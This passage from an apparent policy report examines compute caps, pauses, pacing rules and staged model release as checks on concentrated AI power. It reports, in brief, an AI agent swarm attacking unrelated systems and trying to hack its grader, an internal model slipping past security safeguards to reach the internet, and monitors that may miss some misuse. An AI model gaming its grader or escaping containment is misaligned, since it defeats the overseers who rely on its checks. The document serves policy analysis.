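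In a real market, a newcomer might not be able to borrow enough for an auction, and the leader might buy permits it didn't need to keep them from rivals. If companies could save unused permits for later years, they could also stockpile enough for a sudden jump in compute. To prevent concentration, the regulator would need to limit each company's holdings. A limit of one third would give each company in the example 20 units under any of the three rules, but it would also remove most of the efficiency that trading is supposed to provide.

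Bornstein and Bedi propose free permits because they fear companies would move abroad to avoid an auction. They also reject equal shares, arguing that a company such as OpenAI would have to turn away many of its users. That is a real drawback, but reducing the leader's share may be worth it if the aim is to limit concentrated power.

Under their formula, a company's permits equal *O* × *B* × *C*, where *O* is how many operations it uses, *B* is a benchmark for energy per operation, and *C* is an adjustment the regulator can make. If *C* is 1, a company that exactly meets the benchmark can do as much computing as before. One that uses half as much energy per operation gets twice the permits it needs and can sell the rest. This rewards efficient newcomers, but a company that uses more compute also earns more permits, so the formula doesn't fix the total.

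In the model, a permit price provably reduces computing. A company that balances better performance against cost performs (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)) operations without permits and (*k*/(*a*+*b*))^(1/(*k*+1)) with them, where *a* is the running cost per operation, *b* is the permit price per operation, and *k* describes how quickly extra compute stops helping. If *k* is 1 and the permit price is three times the running cost, computing falls by half. The model takes the permit price as given, but a real price would depend on how scarce the permits were.

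More importantly, the scheme covers only the compute that companies use to serve customers. Bornstein and Bedi want to save energy and help smaller companies, and they worry that limiting training would damage research. For protecting checks on power, their scheme is almost the reverse of Kokotajlo's 80/20 rule, because it would make AI more expensive for the public while leaving companies free to train stronger models and use them internally for research.

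### How better algorithms erode a cap

Any cap on compute becomes weaker as developers learn to reach the same performance with less compute. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved roughly every eight months. If the best performance stops improving and an actor with a share *s* of the leader's compute keeps improving its methods at that pace, it catches up after 8 × log2(1/*s*) months. That is about 27 months with 10% of the leader's compute and 53 months with 1%.

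*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the time it takes for the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability to halve at 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. Across that interval, an actor with 10% of the computing power needed now could have to wait between 15 months and almost four years before that was enough.

Most newer estimates are faster. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 tests. To see how much extra compute improves capability, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, each with its own training recipe. They attributed any improvement that compute couldn't explain to better algorithms and data. Their central estimate is that the compute required for a given capability falls sixfold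 a year, halving every 4.6 months. However, the results differed widely between the three families, and the full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in required compute | Catch-up with 10% of the leader's compute | Catch-up with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate | 2.8-fold | 27 months | 53 months |
| Ho and colleagues' 2025 estimate | 6-fold | 15 months | 31 months |
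| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 12 months | 24 months |

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a still higher figure, which would shorten these times to about seven and 13 months. The figure is based on the models that reach each level of capability with the least computing power, so it may fit developers who are catching up better than those in the lead. But followers often learn from the leaders' models, and they might not keep up that pace if the leaders stopped. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a more cautious range of two- to sixfold a year.

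These catch-up times apply if everyone else stays at a fixed capability. A compute cap alone wouldn't keep them there, because developers at the cap could also improve their methods. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year on their scale, and they estimate that better methods would still add about 0.3 units a year if training compute stopped growing. A cap would then slow progress by a little under half. If the same proportion held today, capability would double every six to seven months instead of every 3.6 months. During an 18-month wait for new rules, AI would become six or seven times as capable instead of 32 times.

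### Whether a cap would slow algorithmic progress

Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, even though researchers need compute to find and test new methods. He examined 36 innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute their inventors used. About half would have been possible with only eight H100s, or with no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. A limit of 10^27 FLOP per run would hardly affect experiments of this size.

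But Barnett counts every innovation equally, and a few may account for most of the progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The paper estimates that 88% of the efficiency gains (on a logarithmic scale) came from the transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against data. Both help more as training runs grow, so much of what looks like steady invention may come from using more compute.

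If so, a cap would slow algorithmic progress at the frontier, and small followers would gain less from new methods than the catch-up table implies. An actor with 1% of the leader's compute could need much longer than 31 months. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* supports this view, reporting that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

A new method can take little computing power to invent but need a lot to deliver most of its benefits. By Barnett's figures, the inventors of the transformer used only eight chips, but most of its advantage appeared later in much larger models. The evidence is still limited, since Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from small experiments to training runs about 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, probably because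 of better data. Carlsmith warns that AI systems that do research could speed up the search for new methods.

### Lowering the cap

To keep capability roughly constant, a regulator would have to keep lowering the cap. At a sixfold yearly improvement, a limit of 10^27 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10^26 after one year and 4.6 × 10^24 after three, which is less than OpenAI probably used to train GPT-4. If a training run lasts 100 days and the chips work at half their peak speed, reaching the original limit would take about 230,000 H100s, and reaching the limit after three years would take about 1,100.

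Many more organizations can afford 1,100 chips, and they are much easier to hide. *The Closing Window* warns that dangerous training could eventually move to small clusters that nobody monitors. Aguirre accepts that the limit may have to fall, and that compute might one day become a poor guide to what a model can do. Sastry and colleagues recommend not regulating small-scale computing, partly to protect privacy, but a regulator could not follow that advice if the cap fell far enough. Universities and start-ups would then face limits that at first applied only to the largest companies.

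## Pausing or pacing the development of new models

Compute caps limit how much computing power developers can use, whereas a pause or a pacing rule limits what they may develop with it. A pause halts work on models beyond a stated level. Pacing lets models keep improving, but more slowly. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles per hour.

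### Four kinds of restriction

A fixed-term pause lasts for an agreed number of months. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter whose signatories asked all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. A fixed term gives nobody the power to prolong the pause, but the pause may well end before anyone is ready.

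A conditional pause lasts until developers or governments have met some requirement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes one. Countries would halt dangerous advances until AI development could proceed without catastrophic risks, and people would keep today's safe applications. Setting a condition avoids restarting too soon, but whoever judges whether it has been met can also prolong the pause. And if the condition concerns only safety, the pause could end before legislators have done anything about concentrated power. They might want a further condition, such as a legal right for independent auditors to inspect the leading developers.

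A speed limit on AI-driven research slows the loop in which AI systems help build better ones. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* calls this the biggest question in the pacing debate.

Finally, the leading developer can slow down alone, without a treaty or law, but this can slow frontier development only until its rivals catch up.

| Restriction | What triggers it | What may continue | Who ends it | How outsiders can check |
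|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-term pause | An agreed date | Work on models below the limit | Nobody, since it expires | Monitoring of large data centres |
| Conditional pause | A treaty, or a model reaching a dangerous level | Use of existing models, safety research | Whoever judges the condition | Inspections and tests |
| Speed limit on AI-driven research | Completion of a much stronger model | Research with older models, safety work on the new one | Nobody, since each wait expires | Usage logs and evaluators inside the company |
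| Leader spending its lead | The leader's own decision | Whatever the leader chooses | The leader | Only what the leader discloses |

A speed limit is the hardest of these for outsiders to observe. A large training run uses a whole data centre for months, but when an engineer asks a new model to improve training code, the only record is in the company's own logs.

### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 proposals

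The labs did not pause in 2023. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a good objection to a pause for safety research, but a weaker one to a pause to protect checks on power, since a legislature can write audit rules or divide authority over military AI without a dangerous model to study.

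By mid-2026, attention had shifted to AI that improves AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company was giving AI systems a growing share of its development work. This trend could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic did not consider this inevitable, but thought it could happen sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

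Scientific American reported doubts about Anthropic's call for a pause, which came days after the company confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Some sceptics saw the call as business strategy, and one person told the magazine that Elon Musk would never slow down.

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They wanted the ability to slow down, not an immediate halt. Mowshowitz quotes a commenter who had no idea how anyone would measure the speed limit, which remains a fair question.

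Amodei's September essay gave two reasons for acting soon. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, then tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

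He proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company, with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favourably. Karpf objects to letting the leader of the company that is winning the race set its pace.

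Amodei wants the extra time mostly for alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. But he also writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and welcomes "more time for the necessary public deliberations". He thinks delaying models from reaching critical levels of capability by even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. That would also be enough time for a legislature to pass a law, if it started promptly.

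### The November plan

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines possible US legislation. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build the technology first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can make it safe. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the plan, explains that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. There are five principles:

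1. Developers would assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed private testers would test the models, and could block both releases and internal training.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors sometimes do.
4. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one.
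5. Developers could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds until safety and security had improved to match.

The capability thresholds would in effect require any developer that reaches one without adequate safeguards to pause. Amodei can support them and still reject a general pause because a developer with adequate safeguards would never have to stop. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that he is also open to limiting the computing power used for AI research. He prefers thresholds because they give companies a reason to develop safer technology. A federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause was warranted if Congress gave it that power.

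The authority to block internal training may matter most for preventing concentration of power. Someone planning to seize power could use a model without releasing it, so rules that apply only from release would come too late. Embedded evaluators might also notice if an executive had unmonitored access to the strongest system, but only if they looked for it. A safety test designed around cyberattacks or biological weapons would probably miss it.

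Amodei also wants to leave other checks in place. Federal law would mainly set a minimum, and states could go further in most areas. Companies would remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they followed the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points, although he considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. These provisions matter because state legislatures and courts could still act if a single federal regulator were slow or came under the influence of the companies it oversees.

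### How the waiting period would work

Suppose a developer finishes model B on 1 March and has to wait 90 days before using it to help make model C more capable. Until 30 May, only the older model A could help with that work. The developer's researchers could still study B's safety, and the waiting period alone would not stop customers from using B.

If each new model needs its predecessor's help, a 90-day wait allows about four generations a year and a 60-day wait about six. One attraction of the rule is that it would hardly affect a developer that took six months over each model anyway, but would greatly slow development in an intelligence explosion, when a generation might take only weeks.

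However, the wait would not limit how much better each generation could be. A developer might also avoid the wait by making several small upgrades, none of them "significantly more capable" than the last. Five upgrades of 10% each compound to a 61% improvement. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a full wait.

It is also hard to decide what counts as help. Designing a training method clearly does, but it is less clear whether fixing the software that schedules experiments or summarizing research papers does. A broad definition would make ordinary office work illegal for 90 days, while a narrow one would let much of the loop continue.

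### What is binding and what is voluntary

No law yet requires AI developers to follow any of the pauses or waiting periods proposed in 2026. Amodei's five principles are suggestions for legislation, and Congress has not passed any of its bills on frontier AI.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary. President Trump signed it on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent outsider assess it, and have a board committee oversee the results.

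The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and none of its four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that the accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for AI safety.

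The accord is a weak check on power because the auditors report to the board of the company they examine. That might restrain a reckless chief executive, but it does little if the board supports him, and legislators and the public may not learn what the auditors found. Voters may want more than the accord provides. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from that September in which 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development.

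The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reports that Anthropic will unilaterally wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Amodei recommends that everyone wait 60 to 90 days. He has said that Anthropic's waiting period may grow, and that even a short delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. According to Parekh, safety and security researchers can use the model during the wait.

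Anthropic also postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January. It wants to use that time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. These are real sacrifices, but Anthropic decides when the delay ends, and it can drop the waiting period, which it calls an experiment.

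OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) also reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later proposed evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. They too were describing a rule they would like, and it does not bind OpenAI.

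How much one company can achieve by pausing or pacing development depends on its lead. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival is three months behind, Anthropic has given up half its lead. At the recent pace, capability on METR's time-horizon measure grows about 30% in six weeks.

Delaying the leading company's next model makes the race more even, which probably reduces the risk that one company escapes all competition. But it gives legislators very little time, because it doesn't change when the rival reaches the same level. The leader can also keep improving its methods while it waits, so starting a model six weeks late may delay its completion by less than six weeks.

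### What 60 to 90 days could achieve

A wait of this length suits safety testing. METR's study of Anthropic's research took eleven weeks. Testers can prepare many of their tests in advance and begin as soon as they get access to a model. Two weeks would be enough to run existing tests, but probably not to investigate a surprising result.

Legislatures are much slower. Amodei's earlier essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Most of the draft SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, and a 60-to-90-day wait covers only a ninth to a sixth of that time.

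Courts can act within 90 days, but mainly in emergencies. An American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days, then an injunction that lasts until trial. In an ordinary lawsuit, the defendant normally has 21 days after receiving the complaint to formally answer it, so a 14-day wait could end before the company had replied to a case filed on the first day.

Repeated waits could help legislators more. If a developer produced a new generation every three months, six generations would take 18 months. If every model after the first had to wait the full 90 days for its predecessor's help, they would take about 33 months, giving a legislature roughly 15 more months before the sixth arrived. The real gain would be smaller because older models would keep helping with research. Still, legislators benefit from the total delay, whereas safety testers need time with each particular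 model.

Legislators would also need information early. A law could require developers, on the first day of each wait, to tell a regulator and a legislative committee what the new model can do. It could also let the regulator extend the wait if testing revealed something dangerous. Without such a power, officials might spend 90 days learning about a problem and still have to let the wait end.

### Antitrust law and joint slowdowns

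Companies could slow down together without waiting for Congress, but agreeing to do so might be illegal. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a bare agreement to limit output much like price-fixing, because both deprive customers of the benefit of competition. If the leading AI companies promised each other not to train stronger models for six months, each could stop racing without fear of losing customers, which would make the promise effective for safety but also make it look like a cartel agreement.

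Authorities have previously acted against agreements to slow technology. In 1969 the US government sued the big carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Unlike the carmakers, which held back equipment that protected the public, AI companies would be holding back something potentially dangerous.

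A good motive might not protect AI developers from antitrust law if they agree to slow down together. An American engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence because it was for Congress to decide whether competition was harmful in a particular industry.

Antitrust law allows a company to slow down alone, and it allows competitors to lobby together for a law that slows them all. It generally treats joint work on safety standards more leniently than an agreement on output, so the regular meetings on best practices that the White House accord calls for are probably less legally risky than a shared promise about when to train the next model.

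Congress could exempt a coordinated slowdown from antitrust law, but antitrust law is one of the checks that a slowdown is supposed to protect. Under a broad exemption, the leading companies could meet privately, learn each other's plans and slow down in a way that kept newcomers behind. A safer exemption would cover agreements on the pause or waiting period, but not on prices, customers or wages. Officials would attend the meetings and publish what the companies agreed to, and the exemption would expire unless Congress renewed it. A law that imposed the same wait on every frontier developer would not need an exemption.

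### The jump when a pause ends

During a pause in training, factories can still make chips and researchers can still find better methods. These chips and methods can accumulate into an overhang, which developers could use all at once when the pause ended. If quarterly sales of AI computing power kept growing at Epoch AI's figure of 2.5-fold a year through a three-year pause, they would be about 16 times (2.5^3) as high at the end as at the start.

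Better methods would multiply the effect. The table uses Ho and colleagues' estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year. It also uses half that exponential rate, about 2.4-fold a year, because a pause would probably slow the search for new methods.

| Length of pause | Growth in quarterly chip supply | With methods improving at half the usual rate | With methods improving at the full rate |
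|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 year | 2.5-fold | 6-fold | 15-fold |
| 3 years | 16-fold | 230-fold | 3,400-fold |

These figures measure effective computing power, not capability or political power, but they suggest that a short pause creates little overhang and a long one could create a great deal.

Today's largest companies would be best placed to exploit a pause on new models. They own data centres and can pay for chips and research staff with earnings from existing models. A start-up with few customers might not survive three years without a new model. Governments with their own data centres could also benefit, as could any developer that ignored the pause.

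A small head start would matter much more than usual right after a pause. If developers made three years of progress in the first six months, they would be moving at six times the normal speed, so a company that restarted one month before the others would gain the equivalent of a six-month lead. An official who set the end date could give a favoured company that head start by telling it the date early. A company that had secretly prepared its training run would gain a similar advantage.

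Even so, an overhang doesn't automatically make a pause worse than no pause. Without the pause, developers would have used the chips as they arrived, and AI would have been far more capable by the third year. After a restart, developers would probably move back towards the level they would otherwise have reached, but there is no obvious reason they would overtake it, since they would have similar chips and less experience of training large models.

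A pause could leave power more or less concentrated, depending on what happened during it. If legislators did nothing and most competitors went bankrupt, the survivor could then advance at a pace no check had ever had to handle. If several developers stayed ready to restart and auditors already had legal access to them, three years of preparation would probably outweigh the faster progress that followed.

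The 16-fold figure may also be too high. Companies buy many chips because they expect to train better models, so a long and credible pause would reduce orders. Demand from customers who use existing models might keep growing, but probably not as fast. Developers also could not use 16 times as much computing power immediately, since very large training runs tend to fail in new ways that engineers would need time to fix.

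Governments could shrink the overhang further by limiting chip production or ownership during the pause. This would also address the "dry tinder" criticism of the AI Futures Project's plan. Governments could let companies use the chips to serve customers, but the chips would still be available for training later.

A gradual restart would deal with the jump more directly. If a regulator raised the limit on training compute 2.5-fold at the end of the pause and again six and 12 months later, developers would reach the 16-fold level a year after the restart instead of immediately. Each increase would apply to all developers on the same published date, so none could gain from advance notice. The regulator could also postpone an increase if the previous one had produced a model that auditors could not yet assess. Better methods would add to the effect of each increase, so the steps might have to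 be smaller than the chip figures alone suggest.

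## Releasing models in stages

Staged deployment limits who can use a model after it is built, while a pause or a pacing rule limits what developers may build. The developer gradually offers the model to more users, or for more uses, and reviews the results before each step. The last possible stage is open weights, publishing the numbers that make up the trained model so that anyone with suitable chips can run and modify it.

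| Stage | Who can use the model | What reviewers examine before the next stage | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff | Dangerous abilities, deception, attempts to get around security | The developer, sometimes with outside testers |
| Selected partners | Dozens or hundreds of vetted organizations | Incidents at the partners, resistance to misuse | The developer, partners, sometimes government testers |
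| Paying customers | Businesses and subscribers | Signs of misuse, complaints | Mainly the developer |
| The public | Anyone with an account | What people could do if they removed the safeguards | Mainly the developer |
| Open weights | Anyone with enough chips | No later stage exists, and nobody can recall the model | Nobody |

OpenAI went through several of these stages with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and access was restricted at first, before the model became more widely available inside the company as a coding agent. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organizations got it first and that paying customers would follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities.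 A few days may be enough for OpenAI to catch an obvious fault, but no outside institution can do much in that time.

Developers mostly review their own models, though outsiders sometimes help. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organizations tested one model's safeguards in the weeks before its release. The MONITOR Act, a bill in the US Senate, would require approval before release.

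In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that qualified outsiders test models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a release only because of these risks, and the rules would include protections against political favouritism. That would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked, but it would also mean the government couldn't block a release for the risk of concentrating power.

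### What the checks gain from a gradual release

Staged deployment lets institutions encounter a new capability while few people have it. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in every 10,000 sessions. A test of 1,000 sessions has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. Fifty partners running 200 sessions each per day would together see it about once a day, often enough for someone to notice. If 100 million people each used the model once a day, the harm would happen 10,000 times a day.

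OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited use inside the company, a model designed for long tasks failed in new ways that OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

A regulator who hears about an incident at an early-access partner can start writing a rule before the model reaches everyone. Rivals learn what is now possible and can start on a competing product, and voters get some idea of what is coming. Courts benefit less because they have to wait for a case, but a harm to 50 users is easier to remedy than a harm to 50 million.

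All this requires partners who are free to talk about what they find. If their contracts forbid it, only the developer learns much. What partners can discover also depends on who they are. Security companies will probably find out a lot about hacking but very little about propaganda or job losses.

### The gap between insiders and everyone else

Delaying a model's release does not delay development. While outsiders wait, the developer's staff can use the new model and build the next one. If AI capability doubles every *d* months and a developer holds each model for *h* months, its best internal model is 2^(*h*/*d*) times as capable as its best public one.

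| Time before release | Gap if AI doubles every 3.6 months | Gap if AI doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 9 months | 5.7-fold | 1.7-fold |

If a developer always waits the same length of time before releasing a model, the gap between its internal models and the public ones stays the same. But a cautious developer would probably wait longer as models became more dangerous, which would widen the gap. Regulators, journalists and smaller companies would then be using public models while trying to restrain people with much better ones. Slower development makes a long delay far less worrying, so staged deployment works better alongside a limit on development than as a substitute for one.

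Kokotajlo criticizes AI companies for automating their own jobs before everyone else's. Part of his objection, which he gave in the 80,000 Hours interview, is to a large gap between the AI that a company or government has and the AI that the public understands and can use. He fears that a few chief executives, or one president, could control a few giant armies of AI "supergeniuses". Under his plan, companies would have to publish their research, which would help others catch up.

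Which work AI automates first matters because a model that does AI research can speed up work on its successor before anyone outside the developer has used the model. If internal use cut the doubling time from 3.6 months to 1.8, a nine-month hold would produce a 32-fold gap. A model that automated accounting first would bring in money but would speed up AI research much less directly.

Commercial pressure discourages developers from holding a model back for long. A developer earns nothing from customers who can't use its model, and it may lose them to a rival that releases sooner. A developer with a big lead faces less of this pressure. It might earn more by keeping the model to itself and using it to trade shares, design products or run its own start-ups, competing with the companies that would have been its customers.

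### Ways to narrow the gap

One solution is to make insiders wait too. Suppose a developer withholds a model from the public for nine months, and its staff may use it only for testing during the first six. The best model they can use for other work is then three months ahead of the public one, so the gap is 1.8-fold instead of 5.7-fold. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposed in November covers only work on the next model, so an executive could still use the new one for hacking or political strategy.

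OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Its monitoring system sends the most serious alerts to staff, who should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. The system is designed to detect problems such as a model gaining unauthorized access or stealing data, so it might miss an improper order from an executive with authorized access.

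Disclosure doesn't change the gap, but it lets institutions start work sooner. OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, published that assessment on 18 August and released the model on 3 September, giving outsiders 16 days' warning. If a developer held a model for nine months and disclosed it on the first day, a legislature that needs 18 months to write rules would finish nine months after the release. If the legislature first heard about the model at release, it would finish 18 months after the release.

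Early access to a model would help the people who check those in power. A court could appoint an expert to test a developer's claim about what the model can do. A legislature's research office could use the model to examine a ministry's figures, perhaps the same one the ministry used to produce them. Opposition parties may need early access most, because a government with exclusive access could look for weaknesses in the parties' computers or get much better advice on how to beat them.

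Giving politicians early access is risky. Each new user makes theft or a leak more likely, and an opposition party could misuse the model. A non-partisan office could run the model for all parties, keep logs and apply the same limits to everyone.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows how staged deployment can protect the public while giving a private company a lot of power. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic offered it only to organizations in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix important software before attackers had similar models.

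Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase among the launch partners. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the models |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 partners get Mythos Preview |
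| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more partners |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, and existing partners can move to Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers after a US government order |
| Late June | Government-approved organizations get Mythos 5 back |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |
| 1 September | The public has Fable 5.1, while vetted partners have Mythos 5.1 |

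Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains how the company chose the second group of members. A successful attack on any member's software could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most members it could affect more than 100 million people. The new members came from more than 15 countries, included power, water and healthcare organizations, and had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. By the time of the expansion, the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking and repairing them was the slowest part of the work.

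The public waited nine weeks for a model of this class. At a 3.6-month doubling time, that is a gap of about 1.5-fold between the partners and the public. The gap between Anthropic's staff and the public would have been larger, since the staff had the model before the partners did. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out how quickly Anthropic went from considering all existing safeguards insufficient to releasing a public version.

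However, the public version didn't give users the same hacking capabilities that partners had. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. When a user asks Fable 5 about hacking, a separate AI system detects the request and passes it to an older, weaker model. Partners could use Mythos 5 without those restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports a similar division in September, almost five months after the first restricted release.

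The government's intervention in June created a different inequality. The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer because it saw no other way to comply immediately. By Anthropic's account, the order did not cover its American staff. Anthropic believed that officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, but thought the evidence showed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

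Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the public lost access for 18 days. For part of that time, the government decided which organizations could have Mythos 5. Reviewing a model between stages can therefore give officials some of the control over access that a developer would otherwise have.

Many people in computer security supported the original restriction. Willison (2026) accepted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* that the software industry needed time to prepare, since similar capabilities would soon spread. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months.

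Critics were more concerned about who chose the partners. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, wanted all relevant institutions to have access. Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reports that he worried excluding some would distort competition. A bank that can search its systems with Mythos has an advantage over one that can't.

European legislators objected too. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* quotes one who said Europe could not be autonomous if Washington decided which models it could see. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, gave a more practical explanation: the British institute had a proven record as a tester, while the EU's AI Office was still unproven. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported in June that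 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would join Glasswing.

OpenAI also indirectly criticized the choice of partners. When it announced its own security programme, it said it wanted to avoid "arbitrarily deciding who gets access for legitimate use and who doesn't". *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, a newsletter post that quotes this, proposes giving Glasswing its own board and funding so that Anthropic would no longer lead it.

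The restriction seems justified, since partners could repair some of those 10,000 flaws before attackers had a similar model. But the critics are right that one company should not choose the partners alone. An independent board could have kept the restriction and chosen partners by published criteria. It could also have considered institutions that check power, such as courts and opposition parties. These would not normally qualify under Anthropic's approach, because it selected organizations mainly for the software they maintain.

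### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

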